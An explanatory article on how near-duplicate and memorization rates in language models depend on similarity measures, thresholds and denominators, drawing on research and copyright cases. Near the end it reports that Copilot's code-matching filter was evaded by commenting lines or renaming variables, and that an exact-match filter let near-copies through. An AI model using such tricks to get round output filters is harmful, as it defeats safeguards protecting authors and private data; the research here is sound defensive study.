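# Measuring near-duplicates when no similarity threshold has an agreed meaning

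## What a near-duplicate is and what goes into a memorization rate

A near-duplicate is an item that differs from another only in ways that do not matter for the purpose at hand. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a pair of sentences in a public collection of news text that begin like this:

> I left for California in 1979 and tracked Cleveland's changes on trips back …

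> I left for California in 1979, and tracked Cleveland's changes on trips back …

The rest of the two sentences is worded identically, so they differ only in the comma and a stray space before the final full stop. Most people would call one a copy of the other, but a test for identical strings finds no match.

Such pairs are a problem for people who study generative models, the AI systems that produce text, code or images. These models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, the very large collections of existing work they learn from. This raises privacy concerns when the material is someone's home address, and copyright concerns when it is a chapter of a novel. Developers and outside researchers therefore publish memorization rates, the share of tested items or outputs that they count as memorized. Every such rate depends on how much difference the researcher chose to overlook,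 and the field has not agreed on how much to allow.

### The usual test

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and training shifts those probabilities towards the training text. The model mostly learns general patterns this way, but it can also store a particular passage. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) call this "memorization", which shows up as an unusually high probability for that passage. They use "extraction" only for getting a memorized passage out of the model by prompting it. A model may have memorized a passage that no known prompt brings out, so a failed extraction does not show that the passage is absent.

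Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, set out the test that most later work follows. They split a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, prompt the model with the prefix, and compare its output with the suffix. The model generates by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so produces one fixed output. In their example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", the prompt is "My phone number is", and the passage counts as extractable if the model outputs the digits. In the experiments the suffix was 50 tokens long, about 127 characters on average, and only an exact match counted.

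Researchers use the term "discoverable memorization" for what this test finds, because the tester needs the training data to write the prompt. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from extractable memorization, where somebody without the training data could write a prompt that gets the model to produce the memorized text.

Exact matching misses a good deal of memorization. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B, an older open model, a prefix from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation differed slightly from Fitzgerald's text, so the standard test scores the passage as not memorized. But when the model samples from the likelier tokens instead, it produces the exact suffix with probability 0.143 and two slightly altered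 versions with probabilities 0.148 and 0.067. The chance of getting one of these three versions is therefore about 36%.

### Six choices

A memorization rate depends on the model and on six choices the researcher makes: which items to test, what prompts to give, how to generate the outputs, which similarity measure to use, where to set the threshold, and what to divide by. For most of these choices, published results show how much they can change the rate.

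Researchers measure memorization on samples because testing the whole training set would take too long. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a full test of a 6-billion-parameter model would take over 30 years on a single graphics processor. One of their samples deliberately favoured long passages and passages that occur many times in the training data. They could extract 65% of the sequences in that sample using prefixes of 450 tokens. In a random sample they could extract only about 7%, even with longer prefixes of 950 tokens. The 65% is a worst case by design, not an estimate of the share of the training data that the model has memorized.

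Prompts matter about as much. In the sample rich in duplicates, a 50-token prefix extracted 33% of sequences, roughly half of what 450 tokens extracted. Text placed before the prefix also matters. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) tested 50,000 web passages on three open models, giving each prefix alone, then after a related document, then after an unrelated one. Adding a document generally stopped more passages from being extracted than it newly made extractable, but it always made some newly extractable. If the prompt includes the passage and asks the model to repeat it, the rate is meaningless, because a capable model will repeat the passage whether or not it saw it in training.

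The decoding method made less difference to Carlini and colleagues' totals. They compared greedy decoding with beam search, which tracks many candidate continuations and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. Beam search raised the rate by just under 2 percentage points on average and 5.6 at most. But the two methods produced the same output only 45% of the time, so the total can stay stable even when many of the passages counted as memorized change.

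A researcher can compare an output with a training text by counting edits, counting shared phrases, or comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model uses to represent items. The researcher must also decide which training text to compare the output with. For passages that occur 100 times in the training data, Carlini and colleagues found that 15.8% of outputs matched the passage's true continuation, and 32.6% matched text anywhere in the training data.

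A memorization rate also depends on a threshold, the score at or beyond which a pair counts as a copy. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google's account of a family of open models, gives two rates. It counts a continuation as "exactly memorized" if every token matches, and "approximately memorized" if it matches up to an edit distance of 10%. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, so 10% would allow five changed tokens on a 50-token suffix. The approximate rate was on average roughly 24 times the exact rate.

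Memorization rates with different denominators are not interchangeable, yet the denominator is the part of the rate that gets the least attention. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) generated ten outputs from each prompt and counted an output as copied if it contained either a full match of at least 20 tokens or a matching span of at least 50. For one pairing of model and training corpus, 1.04% of outputs contained such a match, while 2.5% of prompts led to one at least once. These figures describe the same outputs and differ because a prompt that leaked at all did so in 4.2 of its ten tries on average, and 42% of 2.5% is about 1%. Lee and colleagues divided by tokens instead, and found that over 1% of the tokens their model wrote without any prompt belonged to memorized passages.

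### An invented example

Suppose a researcher gives a model five prompts, generates two outputs from each, and scores each output's similarity to the true suffix on a scale from 0 to 1. All the scores are made up.

| Prompt | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| D | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| E | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The memorization rate then depends on the threshold and the denominator:

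| Threshold | Copies | Share of outputs | Share of prompts with at least one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 100% |

Every rate in the table is calculated correctly from the same model behavior. A developer who wanted to reassure people could report 10%, and a litigant could report 100%.

How much a small change of threshold matters depends on where the scores lie. At any threshold from 0.63 to 0.76, six outputs count as copies and the rate is 60%. At 0.77, the output that scored 0.76 no longer counts and the rate falls to 50%. Similarly, in real data, when Satvaty and colleagues added a document before the prefix, the passages that changed status were mostly those that had scored close to the threshold, and passages far from it almost never changed.

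### Where the similarity score came from

The problem is older than language models. In the mid-1990s, engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation built AltaVista, an early web search engine. Broder (2000), in *Identifying and Filtering Near-Duplicate Documents*, recalls a colleague's complaint that half the first page of results was often a single document in many variants. The variants differed in formatting, small corrections or a logo. Existing fingerprinting methods did not help because they were designed to give different fingerprints to any two documents that differed at all.

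Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, had published a solution in 1997. Choose a number *w* and list every run of *w* consecutive words in each document, letting the runs overlap. Broder called these runs shingles. Write *S(A)* for the set of shingles in document *A* and *S(B)* for the set in document *B*. The resemblance of the two documents is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number of different shingles in the two together:

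$$r(A,B)=\frac{|S(A)\cap S(B)|}{|S(A)\cup S(B)|}$$

The ratio is 0 when the documents share no shingles and 1 when their sets of shingles are identical. It is called the Jaccard similarity, a general measure of set overlap that Broder applied to short word sequences.

Broder's own example compares "a rose is a rose is a rose" with "a rose is a flower which is a rose". With single words as shingles, the sentences share three words (*a*, *rose*, *is*) out of five, which gives 60%. Longer shingles give other scores, and so does counting each repeated shingle separately:

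| Words per shingle | Ignoring repeats | Counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 43% | 30% |

So the same pair of sentences can score from 30% to 70% under the same named measure, depending on two settings that could easily appear only in a paper's appendix.

Comparing every pair among the 30 million pages of an early AltaVista crawl was impractical, so Broder also showed how to estimate resemblance from a small random sample of each page's shingles. This technique, MinHash, is still widely used to clean training data. Lee and colleagues used it to find the pair about Cleveland.

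### Why no threshold has an agreed meaning

Similarity is a matter of degree. Broder noted that consecutive versions of a paper may well be roughly the same, while version 100 is far from version 1. A threshold has to set a cutoff somewhere between those two versions, and nothing in the drafts determines where.

The right threshold also depends on what the comparison is for. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues grouped related web pages using a resemblance threshold of 50%, which put 12.3 million of the 30 million pages into 3.6 million clusters. To drop redundant pages from AltaVista's index, Broder used the same measure but wanted a far stricter cut-off, and described a filter that catches half of the pairs whose resemblance is about 91%. A stricter cut-off makes sense there because wrongly dropping a page from the index, so that people can no longer find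 it, does more harm than putting it in the wrong group.

Sometimes the few words that differ between two texts are the only ones that matter. Lee and colleagues' method also matched two flight advertisements with identical wording, one for Halifax to Basel and the other for Maui to Dubrovnik. Someone cleaning a web crawl can discard one of them, but a traveller can't substitute one flight for the other. Similarly, in the earlier phone number example, if the model writes "My phone number is 555-6780", 26 of the 27 characters are right, but the model hasn't leaked the number. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, argues that the definition of what is in a training set should match the consequences people care about. The definition of a copy should match them too.

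A similarity score also doesn't carry over from one measure to another. If five well-spaced words in a passage of 50 different words are replaced with new ones, the edit similarity (1 minus the word-level edit distance divided by the length) is 0.90. The Jaccard similarity with five-word shingles is only 0.30, because each version has 46 shingles and each replaced word changes five of them, leaving 21 shared shingles out of 71 distinct ones. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore count the pair as a copy only under edit similarity. Even a perfect score is ambiguous, since two texts with the same words in a different order have a resemblance of 100% when the shingles are single words.

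The choice of method can also reverse a comparison between datasets. Lee and colleagues searched for duplicates in C4, a large web corpus, and LM1B, the collection of news sentences. LM1B had a higher share of near-duplicate examples (4.86% against 3.04%), but C4 had a much higher share of tokens inside exact repeats of at least 50 tokens (7.18% against 0.76%). LM1B scored so low on the second measure because 90% of its examples are under 50 tokens long, too short to contain such a repeat.

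Researchers mostly set similarity thresholds by judgement, study by study. Lee and colleagues required an edit similarity above 0.8. *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (Ishihara, 2023) reports that a widely cited cut-off of 0.75 on BLEU, a score for shared word sequences, was chosen by looking over examples. *Near-Duplicate Sequence Search at Scale for Large Language Model Memorization Evaluation* (Peng, Wang and Deng, 2023) defines near-duplicates as sequences whose Jaccard similarity exceeds "a given threshold" and leaves the number to the user. *Zyda* (2024) describes a training corpus in two versions, one with duplicates removed at 40% similarity and the other at 80%. The 40% version became the main release because a small model trained on it did slightly better. That result is a good reason to prefer a training set, but it doesn't show whether two texts with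 40% similarity are copies.

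## Deciding which kind of copying the measurement should catch

If the definition of a copy should match the consequences people care about, a researcher has to identify those consequences before choosing a measure. They determine which differences between two items are harmless, which rule out calling them copies, and whether a missed copy is worse than a false alarm.

The costs of the two mistakes imply a cut-off. Suppose a researcher can estimate the probability *p* that a pair really is a copy in the relevant sense. Write *C*<sub>miss</sub> for the cost of overlooking a copy and *C*<sub>false</sub> for the cost of flagging a pair that isn't one. Flagging the pair has the lower expected cost when

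$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the researcher should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being a copy. If the ratio is reversed, that threshold becomes 90%. Converting a similarity score into a probability takes further evidence, but even a rough ratio of harms shows whether to favor flagging more items or fewer.

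### Leaks of personal data

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, measured how often models reproduce email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet). They ran two sets of pattern-matching software, their own and an older one, over the Pile, a large public training corpus. They checked 1,750 of the hits by hand and kept the 483 real items that their own software had found. Then they took six models from Pythia, an open family trained on the Pile, and gave each one up to 80 tokens of the text that came before the item in the original document. The model continued by greedy decoding, and they scored the result:

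$$\text{ParrotScore}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{|s_2|}$$

Here *s*<sub>2</sub> is the true item, |*s*<sub>2</sub>| is its length in characters, *s*<sub>1</sub> is the model's output and *d* is the edit distance between them. When the output is longer than the true item, the score is based on the stretch of output of length |*s*<sub>2</sub>| that matches best. A score of 1 means an exact copy.

The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The largest model got parts of items right more often than whole ones:

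| Type of item | Whole item exact | Parts exact |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 19.6% | username 26.2%, domain 30.8% |
| IP address | 14.2% | first group of digits 32.3%, last group 19.7% |
| Phone number without country code | 3.3% | area code 19.7%, remaining digits 3.3% |

The phone number figures are rough, since the percentages correspond to 2 whole numbers and 12 area codes out of 61.

Subramani and colleagues point out that even text with a score as low as 0.1 can reveal something, such as a final ".nl" in an email address, which suggests that its owner lives in the Netherlands. A high score can also overstate the harm, as in the earlier example of a phone number with one wrong digit. However, somebody who knew that exactly one of ten digits was wrong would have only 90 numbers to try. ParrotScore weights every character equally, but the harm depends on which characters are right.

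Guessing can also produce low scores. Two random ten-digit numbers agree in one position on average, so a model that had memorized no phone numbers would still average at least 0.1 on them. It could also guess a common email domain, or infer an employer's domain from the text before the address. Subramani and colleagues did not run the same test on items the models had never seen, so their partial matches mix memorization with guessing. A researcher who wants to report memorization has to separate the two, even if a person whose address is revealed may not care which it was.

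For personal data, a missed copy usually does more harm than a false alarm. The person whose address a model gives out is harmed and may never find out, whereas a false alarm removes a harmless string from the training data. Subramani and colleagues' software flagged about 1.28 million strings in the Pile as phone numbers without a country code, but the manual check implies that only about 278,000 (22%) are real. Some of the rest are strings like the programming constant 2147483647, which begins with the Dallas area code. By the formula above, deleting every flagged string is worthwhile if leaving in a real phone number is more than about 3.6 times as bad as removing a harmless string, and most people would probably say it is.

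A single threshold on the whole string works poorly for this purpose. It makes more sense to check each part of an item separately for an exact match and report how often the model reveals the username, the domain or the area code.

### Copyright

In US law, a work infringes copyright if its maker copied from an earlier work and the two are "substantially similar" in their protected parts. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not ideas, facts or stock phrases. A judge or jury therefore has to decide which parts of the original are protected before considering how much of them the later author copied, and the percentage of text that matches doesn't show which parts those are. Copying two lines of a short poem might infringe, even though two recipes may have identical ingredient lists without infringement.

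German law uses a different test, which also has no numerical threshold. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I ruled that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in nine German song lyrics. The claimant, GEMA, manages rights for composers and lyricists. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a named song's lyrics were, with web search turned off. The answers mixed genuine lines with invented ones. In the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the judges noted that neither EU nor German law has a fixed definition of reproduction. They asked whether creative elements of the original were still recognisable in the output, and gave more weight to the details that make a text individual than to the overall impression.

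Under that test, a 25-word chorus was enough, and so were four lines from another song totaling only 15 words. Changed punctuation, a word that ChatGPT spelled three different ways, and the invented lines around the genuine ones made no difference.

A standard memorization test could easily miss these copies. The 15-word passage is a little over 100 characters long, shorter than the average 50-token suffix in Carlini and colleagues' experiments. If invented text follows it, an exact match over 50 tokens fails, and so does a similarity score for the whole song, because the invented lines lower the score. A measurement for copyright purposes therefore needs to find the longest shared passages, however short, and somebody then has to judge whether those passages are creative.

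OpenAI also argued that users can provoke a model into producing protected text, and demonstrated this with a prompt of 13 small riddles whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. LG München I found GEMA's plain questions very different from that prompt, and considered the lyrics too long and complex to have been produced by chance. It also rejected a comparison with two authors who independently write the same thing, because OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. An appeal is pending.

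According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the court dismissed one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. This claim rested entirely on the invented lines, which had made no difference to the copyright claim. The same difference between two texts can therefore be decisive for one purpose and harmless for another, even within a single lawsuit.

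The Munich court treated lyrics memorized inside the model as copies in their own right. A week earlier, in a case brought by the photo agency Getty Images, the High Court in London had found that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the numbers that training adjusts, "do not store an infringing copy" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). The court never decided how similar an image would have to be, because Getty dropped its claim about outputs after the developer, Stability AI, blocked the prompts in question (SCL, *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*). That case is also under appeal, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The two courts may disagree less about the law than about what they found inside two very different models. For now, a developer in Munich has reason to measure what a model has memorized,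 while the London ruling gives developers more reason to look at outputs.

GEMA won again in July 2026, this time against Suno, which generates music. GEMA's staff had typed in the original lyrics, a title and a style, and left the melody to Suno. Munich Regional Court I (2026) recorded that they entered 4 identical prompts for "Mambo No. 5" and 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". Each prompt yields two recordings. GEMA said that other outputs also infringed and that it had selected the clearest ones for the trial. A memorization rate would be 44 times higher for one copy in 8 recordings than for one in 352, but the court's order covers both songs.

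The US case *Doe v. GitHub* raised the question of whether a copy has to be identical. Programmers sued under a statute that forbids removing names and licence terms from a work, alleging that Copilot, GitHub's code-writing assistant, had reproduced their code without this information. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024) reports that the trial judge dismissed the claim because he took the statute to cover identical copies and not substantially similar ones. On appeal, STM, an association of scholarly publishers, argued that requiring identical copies contradicts the wording of the statute, and that texts are especially vulnerable to alteration. According to Mealey's *Microsoft, GitHub Respond To Coders’ AI Appeal; Amici Warn Of ‘Super-Copyright’* (2025), GitHub and Microsoft replied that covering works that merely resemble a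 protected one would have "staggering" results.

In September 2026 the appeals court upheld the dismissal. Miller's opinion for the court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) held that Copilot doesn't remove information from an existing work, because it creates new works that never contained that information. The programmers had alleged that Copilot sometimes produces identical copies. On this reasoning, even a perfect match would apparently not have saved their claim, so no similarity threshold can settle a case like this.

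In copyright, whether a false alarm or a missed copy is worse depends on who is using the measurement. OpenAI and Suno each face fines of up to €250,000 for every breach of the Munich orders, so a developer deciding which outputs to block has good reason to tolerate false alarms. An expert witness who tells a court that a model copied a book has good reason to avoid them.

### Leaks of valuable training data

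Some training data is valuable because it was expensive to make. Suppose a company pays mathematicians to write worked solutions and keeps the solutions secret, and a rival extracts them to train another model. Rewording hardly matters for that purpose, because a solution with new sentences and different names in the problem probably teaches a model much the same thing. But a single wrong sign in the algebra could ruin a copied solution, even though its text would be almost identical to the original.

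Copyright law would tend to treat these two changes the other way round. It doesn't protect methods, so a thoroughly reworded text can fall outside copyright, but copying out the original with one wrong sign is still copying. Researchers who study the value of training data therefore compare embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together.

A company testing its own model before release has reason to set a low threshold, because if it misses a leak, it may release a model that gives away data it can't get back. But a match at that threshold would be poor grounds for accusing a competitor of theft. False alarms are hard to avoid, because a problem may have only two or three good solutions, and people who have never seen each other's work will write similar ones.

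### Research on memorization and generalisation

Researchers also want to know whether a model has learned general patterns or stored particular texts. For this question, a match matters only as evidence of what happened in training. A model that correctly continues "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" has reproduced a sequence from its training data, but researchers learn nothing about memorization from that match.

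In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues measured how much this matters for short passages by testing OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on 10-token suffixes from Wikipedia. The model reproduced 7.54% of the suffixes it had trained on and 1.84% of comparable suffixes it had not. It can't have memorized text it never saw, so roughly 24% of the apparent extractions reflect ordinary predictability. All were exact matches, so a stricter similarity threshold would not have removed any.

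Near-duplicates cause a separate problem when researchers decide what counts as unseen. If the training data contains a passage with slightly different spacing, the model has in effect seen that passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore define membership of the training set *D* with a tolerance ε, using some distance *d* between sequences of equal length:

$$\text{membership}_\varepsilon(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if some } y \text{ in } D \text{ has } d(y,s)\le\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

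When ε is 0, *s* counts as a member only if the training data contains an exact copy of it. A larger ε makes it harder for a text to qualify as unseen. If ε is too small, the comparison group will include near-copies of training text, and when the model reproduces them, the researcher will mistake memorization for predictability.

Which error matters more depends on the claim. Researchers who report that a model memorized a text should worry most about false alarms, but missed copies are the bigger concern for a claim that a model can solve new problems, because the model can answer a test question by recalling a similar one from training. Researchers who make both claims may need to allow only small differences between copies when they count copied outputs, and larger ones when they select unseen texts.

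### One threshold or several

There are good reasons to use one low threshold everywhere. Results from different laboratories would be easier to compare, and developers couldn't pick the threshold that made their model look best. A low threshold would also catch most of the copying anyone might care about, and people with narrower concerns could discard the matches they didn't need.

Three invented pairs show where this breaks down:

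- The training data contains "Contact Anna Visser on 020 555 0143", and the model writes the same line with an 8 as the last digit. Only one of 35 characters differs, so the edit similarity is 0.97.
- A model asked for a 200-word song writes 200 words, including the 25-word chorus exactly and in the right place. None of the other words match, so the word-level edit similarity is 0.13.
- A model rewrites a worked solution to a maths problem in new sentences, keeping every step. Suppose the word-level edit similarity is 0.20.

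Someone measuring copyright infringement needs a threshold of 0.13 or lower to catch the song. That threshold also flags the phone number, which contains nothing creative, and many unrelated texts that share words like "the" and "of". As the threshold rises, it misses the song long before it misses the phone number. Setting a separate threshold for each purpose therefore isn't enough if everyone uses the same measure, because the measure can rank the pairs in the wrong order.

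It is better to choose both the measure and the threshold for each purpose. This gives researchers more freedom to pick convenient settings, so they should write down their choices before they see any scores. They can still report one common setting, such as an exact match over 50 tokens, to compare models, as long as nobody reads it as an estimate of harm. A low threshold is also useful for finding candidates to check by hand, provided the measure can detect the kind of copying in question.

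| Purpose | Phone number with one wrong digit | Exact chorus among invented lines | Reworded maths solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Partial leak: the name and area code are right | No leak | No leak |
| Copyright | Not a copy: nothing creative | Copy, under the Munich court's test | Probably not a copy if only the method is the same |
| Valuable training data | Not a copy: the wrong digit spoils the record | Minor leak at most: one chorus teaches a model little | Copy: most of the training value survives |
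| Memorization or generalisation | Very probably memorized: nine correct digits are hard to guess | Very probably memorized: 25 exact words are unlikely by chance | Undecided until someone tests comparable problems the model never saw |

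## Comparing texts by their wording

Most studies of memorization in language models compare the wording of an output and a training text, not their meaning. Different ways of comparing wording can give different results even for one short sentence.

Suppose the training data contains "The ferry leaves the old harbour at nine" and a model writes "The ferry leaves the harbour at nine sharp". The model has dropped "old" and added "sharp" at the end. This can easily happen in a memorization test, because researchers usually cut the output to the length of the true suffix, so a model that skips a word has room for an extra one.

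### Scoring one sentence

Before comparing texts, the researcher has to decide how to handle capitals, spacing and punctuation. In this example, the researcher converts all letters to lower case, removes punctuation, and splits the text into words at spaces.

Exact matching misses any pair of sentences that differ by even one character. Ignoring capitals and punctuation lets pairs that differ only in a comma match, but it doesn't help when a model corrects a mistake in its training text. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*, the training copy of one passage had "whe" where Fitzgerald wrote "when". The model's most likely continuation supplied the missing letter, so exact matching doesn't count it as a copy.

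The longest run of words the two sentences share is "the ferry leaves the", four words out of eight. This measure works well for finding a copied chorus inside a longer text, because the surrounding words don't affect the length of the run. But a single changed word in the middle of a copied page cuts the longest run in half.

The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. Here the first four words agree. After that the output is one word ahead, so "old" lines up with "harbour", "harbour" with "at", and so on to the end. The distance is 4, although the model made only two changes.

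Edit distance avoids this problem because it allows insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. A computer finds the smallest number of edits by filling in a table. The table below leaves out the first three words because they are identical and need no edits. The training words run down the side and the output words along the top. Each cell holds the smallest number of edits that turns the training words up to that row into the output words up to that column.

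| | (nothing) | the | harbour | at | nine | sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| old | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| harbour | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| at | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| nine | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Write *D*(*i*, *j*) for the cell in row *i* and column *j*. Each cell follows from three of its neighbours:

$$D(i,j)=\min\{\,D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+c\,\}$$

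The first option deletes a training word and the second inserts an output word. The third advances one word in both texts, with *c* = 0 if the two words match and *c* = 1 if one must replace the other. The bottom right cell gives the edit distance, which is 2 here, from deleting "old" and inserting "sharp".

Two edits matter more in eight words than in fifty, so researchers often divide by the length of the longer text:

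$$\text{edit similarity}(a,b)=1-\frac{\text{edit distance}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}=1-\frac{2}{8}=0.75$$

The result depends on whether we compare words or characters. If the model had also written "harbor", the American spelling would change one word out of eight, but only one character out of about 40. Punctuation matters too. If the full stop stays attached to "nine." in the training sentence, the word no longer matches "nine", and the similarity falls to 0.63.

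BLEU comes from machine translation. For each run length from one to four words, it takes the share of the output's runs that also occur in the training text, and then combines the four shares:

$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here *p*<sub>n</sub> is the share for runs of *n* words. A run that the output repeats counts at most as many times as it occurs in the training text. BP is a brevity penalty, which lowers the score when the output is shorter than the training text. Both sentences have eight words, so BP is 1.

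| Words per run | Runs in the output | Runs also in the training sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |

The product of the four shares is 1/16, and its fourth root is 0.50. Because BLEU multiplies the shares, an output with no matching four-word run scores zero. This makes BLEU a poor measure for names and phone numbers.

Now suppose that the model had written "At nine the ferry leaves the old harbour" instead. All eight words survive, but two have moved.

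| Measure | "… the harbour at nine sharp" | "At nine the ferry …" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | No | No |
| Longest shared run | 4 words | 6 words |
| Hamming distance | 4 | 8 |
| Edit distance | 2 | 4 |
| Edit similarity | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| BLEU | 0.50 | 0.77 |

At a threshold of 0.75, only the first output counts as a copy under edit similarity, and only the second does under BLEU. Edit distance has no operation for moving words, so moving two words takes two deletions and two insertions. BLEU matches runs of words wherever they occur in the text, but changing one word in the middle of a sentence breaks up to four of the four-word runs.

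### How long a match has to be

All of these measures also need a minimum match length, because short matches are very common. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* that a model has to memorize short snippets to be fluent in any language. The minimum length is therefore another threshold, and raising it lowers the measured memorization rate just as a stricter similarity threshold does.

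The most common minimum length for a match is 50 tokens. Lee and colleagues used a statistical analysis to choose this minimum for removing repeated passages from training data. They reasoned that two people rarely express an idea in identical words unless one copied the other or both quoted the same source. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes a large web corpus, uses the same minimum. The suffix in a memorization test is also usually 50 tokens long, but testing whether a match of that length proves memorization requires text the model has never seen.

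Papers have sometimes reused the number 50 without its original unit, tokens. *MAP-Neo* (2024), an account of an open bilingual model, says that it follows Lee and colleagues in choosing 50, but then describes windows of 50 characters. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, 50 tokens came to about 127 characters, so 50 characters is only about 20 tokens. Companies also define overlap with the training data differently. According to *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 50 characters for GPT-4, while Meta looked for shared runs of 8 tokens for Llama 3.

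### A filter that blocks only exact copies

Lee and colleagues had already argued for counting outputs within a chosen edit distance of the training text. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) made "approximate memorization" a standard term with *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. They built a filter that eliminates nearly all exact copying, then examined what still got through.

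Before the model outputs a token, the filter, MemFree, checks whether that token would complete a run of ten tokens that occurs in the training data. If so, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and the model has to choose another. Searching 825 gigabytes of text at every step would take too long, so Ippolito and colleagues stored the ten-token runs in a Bloom filter. This is a compact data structure that never misses a stored run but sometimes reports one that isn't there, in this case about 1% of the time. They stored only runs that occur at least ten times in the Pile, which kept the filter to 1.6 gigabytes.

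They tested it on 30,000 passages that Carlini and colleagues had drawn from the Pile, a sample with many duplicates. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and wrote the next 50. Without the filter, the 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo, an open model, reproduced more than 12,000 of the passages exactly. With the filter it reproduced 4, all of which occur fewer than ten times in the Pile and so were not in the filter.

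That is a reduction of more than 99.9% when measured by exact matches. But Ippolito and colleagues found that the model's output often passed the filter because of a tiny change, such as "Wildife" for "Wildlife", "claims" for "claim", or a lower-case letter for a capital.

The filter forces only one change in every ten tokens, so a model that makes as few changes as possible alters 5 tokens out of 50, for an edit similarity of 0.90. If each token is one word, the BLEU score is about 0.76. The filtered outputs in the experiment scored lower than this, around 0.6 regardless of model size, and many diverged from the original after a forced change. Many of those that stayed close were lists of numbers, which are probably less worrying than a private letter.

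Ippolito and colleagues checked how much of the reference answers to standard language tests the filter, with its ten-token minimum, would block. For one test, the filter contained 4.7% of the ten-token runs in the English version and 42.9% of those in the Russian version. GPT-Neo's vocabulary comes mainly from English, so Russian words break into many more tokens and ten tokens cover much less text. A minimum length in tokens therefore requires less matching text in some languages than in others.

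GitHub used a filter of this kind in its commercial product Copilot to suppress suggestions that matched public code over about 150 characters. When Ippolito and colleagues gave Copilot the opening of a well-known function from the video game Quake, it stopped partway through, as intended. When they put a comment mark in front of each line, or gave the variables French names, it produced the whole function. Copilot's output sometimes passed the filter without such changes to the prompt, for example because it misspelled a word in a software licence.

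Models without a filter also follow the style of the prompt. Ippolito and colleagues gave two versions of GPT-3 the first 100 words of 42 open-source licences. The newer version continued 30 nearly word for word when the prompt was unaltered, 25 when it was all in lower case, and 13 when it was all in capitals. A case-sensitive exact match would miss all 13.

### Where the BLEU threshold of 0.75 came from

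Ippolito and colleagues set their threshold for near copies at a BLEU score of 0.75, which they chose by reading examples. They preferred BLEU to edit distance because language researchers find it easier to interpret. In one example that scored 0.76, the model reproduced several lines of a copyright licence, except that it left out one parenthesis and added a different one.

They judged every output above 0.75 to be unambiguously memorized, along with some below it, so they describe the resulting rate as a reliable lower bound. Elsewhere, they warn that the rule may both overcount and undercount, and that a human judge might not agree with every case. The warning seems safer than the lower-bound claim, because the threshold rests on their own reading of samples.

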